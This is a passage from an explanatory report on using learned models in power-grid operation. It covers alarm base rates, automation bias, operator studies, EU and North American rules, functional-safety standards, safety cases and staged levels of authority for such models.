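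*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a larger experiment, with roughly 200 people. Participants rated their confidence in their own decisions on a seven-point scale. Their ratings were 0.2 to 0.4 points higher when the AI expressed high certainty than when it expressed low certainty. Whether the advice was correct made a smaller difference, at most about 0.2 points. Explaining the AI's uncertainty had no detectable effect on these ratings.

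The invented model is 99.9% confident when it misses a failure and 99% confident when it correctly raises an alarm. If operators reacted like these participants, seeing those numbers would reassure them about the misses.

People don't always defer to a confident AI, however. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) tested this in lie detection. When a low-accuracy AI gave a "deceptive" verdict, participants' ratings differed from the AI's by an average of 6 points if it was indecisive and 40 points if it was very confident. For very confident "truthful" verdicts, the average difference was 23 points. Differences tend to grow with confidence because extreme ratings leave more room to disagree, but that doesn't explain why participants resisted accusations more. Operators might likewise doubt a confident alarm more than a confident all-clear, though people may be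 reluctant to call someone a liar for reasons that don't apply to a power grid.

### How many alarms are real?

Suppose 0.5% of states are unstable after a given fault. A better detector than the invented model finds 90% of them and raises false alarms for 5% of stable states. Over 100,000 states, it gives these results:

| | Unstable states | Stable states |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 450 | 4,975 |
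| No alarm | 50 | 94,525 |

Only 450 of the 5,425 alarms are real, or about one in 12. But a state with an alarm is about 17 times as likely to be unstable as a randomly chosen one, so operators shouldn't ignore the alarms.

If the detector screened 100 such faults every 30 minutes, it would raise about 260 alarms a day, or one every five and a half minutes. About 22 of them would be real. At two minutes each, the alarms would take an operator nearly nine hours a day. They would probably arrive in clusters, since a stressful evening can affect many faults at once.

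A good uncertainty estimate could reduce this work. Suppose the model accurately gave 500 of the 5,425 alarms a 60% probability of being real and the others 3%. An operator who checked those 500 first would find about 300 of the 450 detected failures after checking only 9% of the alarms. The estimate would not help with the 50 failures that raised no alarm.

The control system could also simulate each alarm before showing it to the operator. Cremer and Strbac cite 57 seconds per simulation for the French grid, so one machine would need about four hours a day to simulate 260 alarms. The operator would then see about 22 confirmed alarms instead of 260 uncertain ones. Engineers would need extra machines for busy periods.

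### Automation bias and rare failures

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequately checking other information. It is especially dangerous when failures are rare, because people learn from a long run of correct advice that checking is a waste of time.

In the alarm example, 50 of the 94,575 all-clears are wrong, or about one in 1,900. An operator who checked one randomly chosen all-clear in simulation every day would take more than five years, on average, to find a mistake. But 11 of every 12 alarms are false. The operator would learn from experience to dismiss alarms and trust all-clears, even though an unexamined alarm is far more likely than an unexamined all-clear to involve a real failure.

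*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* cites an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's stated confidence influenced what people believed about its answers, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted the answers. So an operator who has seen no mistakes from a model for years might give little weight to a message that the model's output is uncertain.

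Monitoring an automated system can also weaken the skills an operator needs to question it. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) warns that supervisory work on automated trains increases exposure to boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. In a Dutch simulation with human participants, automation increased the workload of traffic and network controllers because its information didn't fit their existing systems and procedures. Operators may therefore have too little to do on an ordinary day and too much when the automation causes problems.

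Engineers could use the failures found in random audits to train operators, who would then see the model make confident mistakes without waiting years for one to have consequences. For example, a training session could include a day with 20 correct all-clears and one wrong one, and instructors could record whether the operator checked the wrong one. This seems worth testing, especially with long gaps between mistakes.

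### Studies with grid operators

Wenskovitch and colleagues tested ACAT, a tool that uses a neural network to help recommend actions that would prevent violations after a contingency. In their pilot study, a single participant worked through seven scenarios on a simulated 118-bus grid with and without the tool.

On his first attempts, the participant took longer with ACAT in four scenarios and less time in three, one of which he solved from memory. ACAT had no statistically significant effect on completion time. In five scenarios, he rated his trust in the tool at about 2 out of 5, compared with 3 or slightly more for the written procedures. ACAT identified locations by number instead of by the substation names that operators know. It also recommended disconnecting customers too often, although he solved every scenario without disconnecting any.

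After the simulated loss of a transformer, the operator took about twice as long with ACAT, made extra checks and trusted it less than the procedures, but his solution required about half as much change to the grid. He had already solved this scenario once without the tool, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

In another scenario with ACAT, the participant found a complete solution on a study screen but left out one action when he applied it to the simulated live grid. He was confident that the action was unnecessary, but some violations remained. These examples suggest what a larger study should measure, but one person's results can't show how other operators would perform. The study also compared recommendations with no recommendations, so it doesn't isolate the effect of showing uncertainty.

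TenneT uses an AI tool, GridOptions, in its control room. It presents several options for preventing overloads up to 24 hours ahead, with evidence for and against each. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) classifies it as assistance under full human control, because operators decide what to do and carry it out themselves.

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with all eight senior operators who use the tool. Everyone completed the 11 set tasks, some with help, and the average success score was 90 out of 100. Trust was moderate, at 69.2. Only three operators rated workload and usability. Their ratings were excellent, but the researchers had chosen two of the three because they did especially well on the tasks. The test included no cases in which the AI gave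 poor advice, so it can't show whether operators would notice a mistake.

The evaluation received funding from AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for grids, railways and air traffic control. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report for the year to September 2025, lists work on evidential networks and conformal prediction. It also describes a test plan with 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios, including ways to measure trust and workload, but gives no results from experiments with operators. In February 2026, the project was still testing its code and planned to integrate the components at RTE in April (AI4REALNET, 2026).

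### When only some operators have AI

An operator's decisions also affect people in other control rooms. A 2025 RAND article describes thousands of simulations in which its researchers gave AI to a growing number of grid operators. The grid performs well at first, "until a critical mass of AI-enabled operators begins to take hold". Operators with AI choose from a much wider range of actions. Those without it struggle to understand these unexpected actions and to respond as the grid's performance begins to fluctuate.

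The article doesn't give the size of the decline or the share of operators at which it began, so engineers can't use it to set a safe limit. But it identifies a risk that tests with a single operator would miss. Suppose an operator using AI reroutes power through a neighbouring region because the model is 95% confident that this is safe. The neighbouring operator sees only the changed flows and may take an action that reverses them. Showing the first operator a more accurate confidence level would not prevent this unless the neighbouring operator also knew about the plan.

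### Should operators have the final say?

In a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC advises that operators should have the final say. This is practical for pre-fault decisions, when an operator has at least several minutes and a few simulated plans to choose from. For emergency controls that must act almost immediately after a fault, people can approve the rules in advance but can't review each action.

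Giving operators the final say doesn't ensure that they use it well. An operator who gets 260 alarms in a day may approve or dismiss most of them without a proper check. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, when the AI performed better than people, people working with the AI did worse than the AI alone.

There is still a good case for NERC's advice. An AI that performs better on average may do worse on kinds of failure missing from its training data, and an operator may have information the model lacks, such as a substation crew's phone report that a switch is stuck. The operator can also take a cheap precaution, such as starting a generator early, without deciding whether the model is right. If many control rooms use the same model, operators who can reject its advice may prevent one mistake from spreading to all of them.

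The evidence favours letting operators decide what to do but, whenever there is time, using a simulation to check whether a state is stable. Operators could also have a standing instruction to simulate conditions in which the model has performed badly, whatever its confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend more research on dividing tasks between people and AI in this way. Only three of the experiments they reviewed assigned people and AI separate subtasks in advance. In those experiments, the combination did slightly better than whichever of the two did better alone (g = 0.22), but the 95% interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the advantage could easily be due to chance.

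## What should a model have to show before it is given authority over a grid?

The evidence required depends partly on law and partly on how much risk a grid operator will accept. Current rules mostly concern accuracy, testing and human oversight. Several also require developers to describe the conditions in which a system may fail, which comes closer to describing epistemic uncertainty.

### When the EU AI Act covers a grid model

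The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if its provider, usually the developer, intends it to be a safety component in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must meet extra requirements.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the EU's definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system intended solely to assist users or optimise performance doesn't have a safety purpose.

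The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) narrow the category further by treating an infrastructure system as high-risk only if a member state has formally identified the organisation using it as critical. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls this category "a narrow gateway" in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. A provider can't avoid the high-risk class simply by requiring a person to approve the system's output.

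The draft includes several examples from electricity grids:

| Use of the system | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns | High-risk |
| Predicting outages and warning the control room, as one of several precautions | Not high-risk |
| Forecasting demand, while separate systems handle safety | Not high-risk |
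| Forecasting imbalances for 15-minute intervals, even if errors could affect grid stability | Not high-risk |

A pre-fault stability model resembles both of the first two examples. One of the Commission's reasons for excluding outage prediction is that a wrong warning doesn't create an outage, which is true of false alarms but doesn't account for misses. If the invented model labels an unstable state as stable and the operator therefore skips the simulation, nobody takes precautions, and the fault could cause a blackout.

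The draft also advises considering whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A model that only sets the order of simulations has such a backup if operators run them all anyway. The case for treating a model as high-risk is stronger if it decides which simulations to skip.

This classification remains uncertain. The European Commission issued its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) in May, before the new definition became law. The guidelines state that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

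The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include grid safety components, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU product-safety laws, such as medical devices.

Models already on the market may have longer to comply. If a provider has lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit of a system before the deadline, the provider can keep supplying the same type without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. The recital that explains this exemption doesn't mention retraining, so it is unclear whether a grid model retrained on new failures would keep the exemption, even though retraining can change which failures the model misses.

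### What the Act requires

According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the Omnibus left the core requirements unchanged. Four of them matter most here:

- **Risk management (Article 9):** The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, and test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance.
- **Data (Article 10):** The training and test data must be sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and the provider must look for gaps in them.
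- **Human oversight (Article 14):** The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it.
- **Accuracy and robustness (Article 15):** The system must be appropriately accurate and resilient to errors, and the provider must state its accuracy in the instructions.

The Act doesn't explicitly require an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A good estimate would help a provider find data gaps or explain a system's limitations, but a provider could also try to comply using written warnings and accuracy figures, such as 99.8% for the invented model.

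Technical standards could define appropriate accuracy, but most don't exist yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems appeared in October 2026. It covers quality management, and the others are still in development.

The Act also does not require an outside body to check a grid model before use. The provider of a high-risk infrastructure system assesses its own compliance. The European Parliament and Council note that, among the uses in Annex III, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems.

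After deployment, providers must report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These reports would rarely reveal a stability model's misses, because most misses cause no incident.

### Rules in North America

NERC's reliability standards become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. No NERC standard appears to set requirements specifically for learned models, and NERC's advice that operators should have the final say comes from a white paper. But several standards apply to a task regardless of which software performs it.

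TOP-010 requires transmission operators to have criteria for judging the quality of the analysis in their real-time assessments, a way to indicate that quality, and a plan for dealing with problems. If an operator used a learned model in these assessments, its criteria could include the detection rate and the results of random audits, though the standard doesn't require either.

To address errors in the simulator, MOD-033 requires planners to compare their grid models with the grid's actual behaviour at least once every 24 months, including its response to a disturbance if a suitable one has occurred. This comparison provides some evidence about whether a surrogate's training labels are right, although planners can learn little about severe disturbances from one mild one.

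PRC-012 covers remedial action schemes, which detect predetermined conditions and respond automatically, for example by disconnecting generators or customers. A reliability coordinator must review a new scheme before it goes into service. Planners must re-evaluate it at least every five years, including what would happen if a faulty component triggered it. Engineers must also analyse every case in which it operates or fails to operate when needed.

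This is the closest North American precedent for giving a learned controller authority to act. But a neural network might act on conditions that nobody specified in advance, so it is unclear whether it would fit a definition based on predetermined conditions. An engineer can list and test every trigger of a conventional scheme. For a network with 272 inputs, testing every combination of just two values per input would take 2^272 tests, an 82-digit number.

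### Guidance from security agencies

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends testing a system on dedicated test equipment first, then with real hardware in more realistic conditions, and only then in production. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published this voluntary advice with eight US and foreign partner agencies. It covers AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

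The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to set performance thresholds below which a process returns to non-AI control. They also warn that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before anyone notices. They think large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions.

CISA and its partners call it vital to understand the states in which an AI system can fail, though they don't explicitly recommend estimating epistemic uncertainty. They also recommend knowing how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and comparing the false positives with the base rate. This is more useful than requiring only high accuracy.

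Their worked example gives less weight to missed failures. It describes a fictional system that predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, and the only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early. Its measures of success are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. A system could meet all three by preventing common, minor failures while missing a rare one that destroys the generator.

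### Aviation and functional safety

Aviation has more detailed guidance on what a learned system should demonstrate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them as a team, but does not yet cover more advanced automation.

Much of EASA's approach depends on the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. Developers define this domain, show that their data represent it, and monitor whether inputs stay within it. For a grid model, the domain might include demand between 20 and 40 GW, wind output up to 5 GW, and at most one transmission line out of service.

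These limits address part of epistemic uncertainty by excluding conditions outside the tested range. But limits set separately for each condition can still allow unfamiliar combinations, so developers would also have to check those. For example, they could require at least 300 test states with high exports, little wind and a line out of service before allowing the model to be used in those conditions. EASA's guidance covers uncertainty in a model's output as well as its accuracy, but following it doesn't guarantee that an estimate based on a few failures will be reliable.

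The Omnibus also lets future EU aviation rules take full account of the AI Act's high-risk requirements, while leaving certification to the aviation authorities.

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with systems that have to work correctly to prevent harm, such as an emergency shutdown. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, assigns safety functions to four integrity levels. For a function that acts only occasionally, the levels limit the probability that it fails when needed:

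| Integrity level | Probability of failure when needed | Consecutive detections needed to show the upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | about 30,000 |

The last column applies the zero-failure calculation to a model that has to detect unstable states. The invented model misses 40% of them, so it wouldn't reach even the lowest integrity level. Besides meeting the numerical limit, a system must satisfy IEC 61508's requirements for how engineers design and check it.

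ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, describes how functional safety could work with AI. It divides AI technology into what existing safety standards can cover, what needs additional methods, and what has no known adequate methods yet. It also describes protective designs, such as a supervising function that limits the AI or a backup that takes over.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance rather than binding requirements. It doesn't make a quantified estimate of epistemic uncertainty a general condition of approval. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to include requirements. A grid model trained on very few failures would probably belong in the last group if it had to work without a supervising function.

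### Safety cases

A safety case could combine these kinds of evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people.

The safety case starts with a claim specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. For example, engineers might claim that at most one in 1,000 grid states cleared by a screening model would become unstable after a certain fault. They divide the claim into smaller ones, give evidence for each, and record the doubts that remain. Safety researchers call these doubts defeaters because, if one is correct, the claim could be false even if the evidence is accurate.

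| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator gives the right labels | Its results match recordings of past disturbances | Few recordings include severe faults or large data centers |
| At most one in 1,000 cleared states is unstable in simulation | A random check of 3,000 cleared states found no failure | The states may all have come from a mild winter |
| Tonight's state resembles the tested states | It is within tested limits and the model has passed tests on similar combinations | The model's inputs may omit something important, such as the voltage at small solar plants |
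| Operators can simulate the flagged states in time | Engineers timed the process on the busiest days of last year | A severe storm could flag far more states |

Suppose engineers are 95% sure of each of the four smaller claims. The probability that all four hold could be as low as 80%, because the four 5% doubts could add up. Testing the model on many more simulated states might raise their confidence in the second claim to 99.9%, but that minimum would rise only to about 85%. After that, recording real disturbances would probably help more than testing the model further.

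Safety cases can also give false reassurance. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that its safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for about 30 years.

A grid company could make the same mistake with a model that has operated for years without causing a blackout. One safeguard is to give an independent team access to the model and the simulator, and reward the team for finding cases that disprove the claim. The company should also decide before testing which results would make it reject the model, so it can't reinterpret a bad result later.

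### Five degrees of authority

The table below is an original synthesis of the evidence in earlier sections, and no regulator has adopted it. Each degree of authority requires the evidence in its own row and in every row above it.

| Degree of authority | Evidence needed | Fallback | Events that should withdraw permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Offline study:** engineers use the model for research and planning | Detection rate and false alarms on separate test data; a written list of tested conditions | Engineers simulate any result that affects a decision | Checks reveal repeated errors, or someone uses the model outside the tested conditions |
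| **Screening with simulation checks:** the model decides which cases operators simulate | Detection rates with confidence intervals for each known kind of failure; random audits of cleared cases; comparison of the simulator with real disturbances | Operators simulate every listed contingency, starting with a fixed list of the most dangerous | Audits find too many failures, the grid changes beyond the tested conditions, or developers retrain the model |
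| **Advice:** the model recommends actions and an operator decides | Simulation of each recommendation; trials in which operators receive some wrong advice; a period of shadow operation | Operators use written procedures that they regularly practise without the model | Operators accept too much wrong advice in drills, or simulations reject recommendations more often than before |
| **Automatic action within verified limits:** the model acts without approval, but a monitor can stop it | Independent verification of the monitor and a simple backup controller; tests of the backup in the difficult states it would receive; proof that the grid can survive the worst permitted action | The monitor switches to the backup controller | The model exceeds a limit, the backup takes over late, or a grid change invalidates the verification |
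| **Unrestricted automatic action:** the model can take any action and nothing can overrule it | Extremely low failure rates for every kind of failure, including those that nobody has listed | None | Operators shouldn't give permission in the first place |

The required evidence arguably increases most between offline study and screening. A screening model doesn't control anything, but nobody looks at most of the cases it clears. When a model recommends actions, an operator at least sees a bad recommendation before acting on it.

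The invented model qualifies for offline study. Operators could also use it to choose which cases to simulate first, provided they still simulate the rest. They shouldn't use it to decide which cases to skip, even during heavy exports, where its test results don't rule out that it misses one failure in 11.

Permission is easier to withdraw if engineers choose a numerical trigger in advance. Suppose a company accepts a failure rate of 0.1% among cleared states and simulates 3,000 random cleared states a week, which takes ten minutes of processor time. At the accepted rate, it would find three failures a week on average. It could suspend screening if it found eight or more in a week, which would happen in about 1% of weeks at that rate. If the failure rate rose to 0.5%, the audit would reach the trigger in about 98% of weeks.

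When the company withdraws the model, it could return it to offline study rather than switch it off, then simulate every case again and investigate the failures from the audit. The company needs to keep enough computing power and trained staff to do this at any time. Otherwise, managers would have a strong reason to ignore the trigger.

### How strict should approval be?

Requiring near-perfect performance can keep out a tool that would improve on current practice. Operators already leave many cases unexamined because they have limited time for real-time studies and the N-1 rule covers only the loss of a single component.

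Suppose engineers have time to simulate 1,000 of 50,000 cases, and 100 of them are insecure. Their usual rules for choosing cases find 40 of the insecure ones, while a learned model choosing the same number finds 70. The model would fail any test that required 99% detection, but rejecting it would leave 30 more insecure cases undiscovered.

Kalra and Groves made a similar argument about self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report. They compared many possible futures and found that allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver usually saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Part of the benefit depended on their assumption that cars already in use would improve with experience.

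The analogy is imperfect because most car crashes affect a few people and happen independently. A grid connects all its users, so a single error can black out a country. A car company also learns from many minor crashes, whereas a stability model's misses usually go unnoticed.

Averages can also hide the cases a new tool handles worse than the old method. In the example with 100 insecure cases, the model finds 70 but might miss ten that the engineers' own rules would have caught, perhaps all with a line out for maintenance. If the model replaces those rules, the company finds more insecure cases overall but loses all protection against that kind.

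The risk grows when several companies buy the same model. Suppose two neighbouring control rooms use independent tools, each of which misses 5% of the failures that could affect both regions. Both rooms would miss 0.25% of those failures. If they use copies of one model with the same inputs, both would miss 5%, which is 20 times as many. Even separately built models may share errors if their developers trained them on the same simulator. Shared errors have already appeared in AI weather models, which tended to be wrong about the same record-breaking events.

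Much of the disagreement depends on whether the model adds to existing checks or replaces them. If the company keeps 500 simulations for its usual rules and lets the model choose another 500, a weak model mostly wastes computing time. A test showing that the combination beats current practice may be enough. If the company wants to drop the old rules, it should have to show that the model also catches what those rules catch.

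Under this compromise, a tool added alongside existing checks can gradually replace them, because staff come to trust it and managers want to save money. Approval should specify which checks must continue. The compromise is also less useful for automatic control, because a controller's wrong action can cause harm even if operators keep all their old checks.

### Shadow operation and staged release

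Supporters of faster approval can reply that shadow operation gives companies an option between full trust and rejection. The model receives live data and engineers record its predictions, but operators don't see or use them. Engineers later simulate the same states and compare the results. This tests the model on real weather, measurement errors and switching configurations without putting the grid at risk.

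A year of half-hourly data gives 17,520 grid states. Simulating one fault in every state, at 0.2 seconds each, takes about an hour. At a base rate of 0.5%, about 88 states would be unstable. If the model detected all 88 and they were independent, engineers could be 95% confident that its miss rate was below about 3.3%. But unstable half-hours tend to come in groups. If the 88 came from 18 stressful evenings, treating each evening as one trial would raise that upper limit to about 15%.

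Shadow operation is useful for finding problems with live data, but it provides only weak evidence of a very low miss rate for rare failures. Engineers can supplement it with simulated variations of the live states, such as the same evening with 10% more demand or another line out. These provide more failures to test on, but engineers have to report them separately because they don't reflect how often failures occur in operation.

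A controller's actions change which states the grid enters, so checking its predictions without acting on them can't fully test it. In Manoharan's test, a new controller caused a rise in overloads that a shadow test based on the old controller's states would not have shown. Engineers can run the new controller in a closed-loop simulation, where its actions affect later states, but the simulation's errors affect those states too.

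Staged release gives the controller authority over the real grid in small steps. A company might first allow it to adjust one generator by up to 20 MW on weekday mornings, with a person watching. If tests and audits go well, the company could extend the hours, then the number of generators, and then the size of the adjustment. Each extension needs evidence from conditions like the new ones, because a quiet month of 20 MW adjustments is little evidence that 200 MW adjustments would be safe during a storm.

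Limiting the controller's total action contains risk more reliably than limiting it to one region, because a disturbance can spread through a connected grid within seconds. Engineers can treat the worst action the controller could take as another contingency and check that the grid would survive it, much as PRC-012 requires for a remedial action scheme that operates by mistake. If the grid has enough reserve to survive losing a 1,000 MW generator, a controller that can change output by at most 100 MW shouldn't exhaust that reserve. It could still overload a line, so engineers also need to check where those 100 MW would flow.
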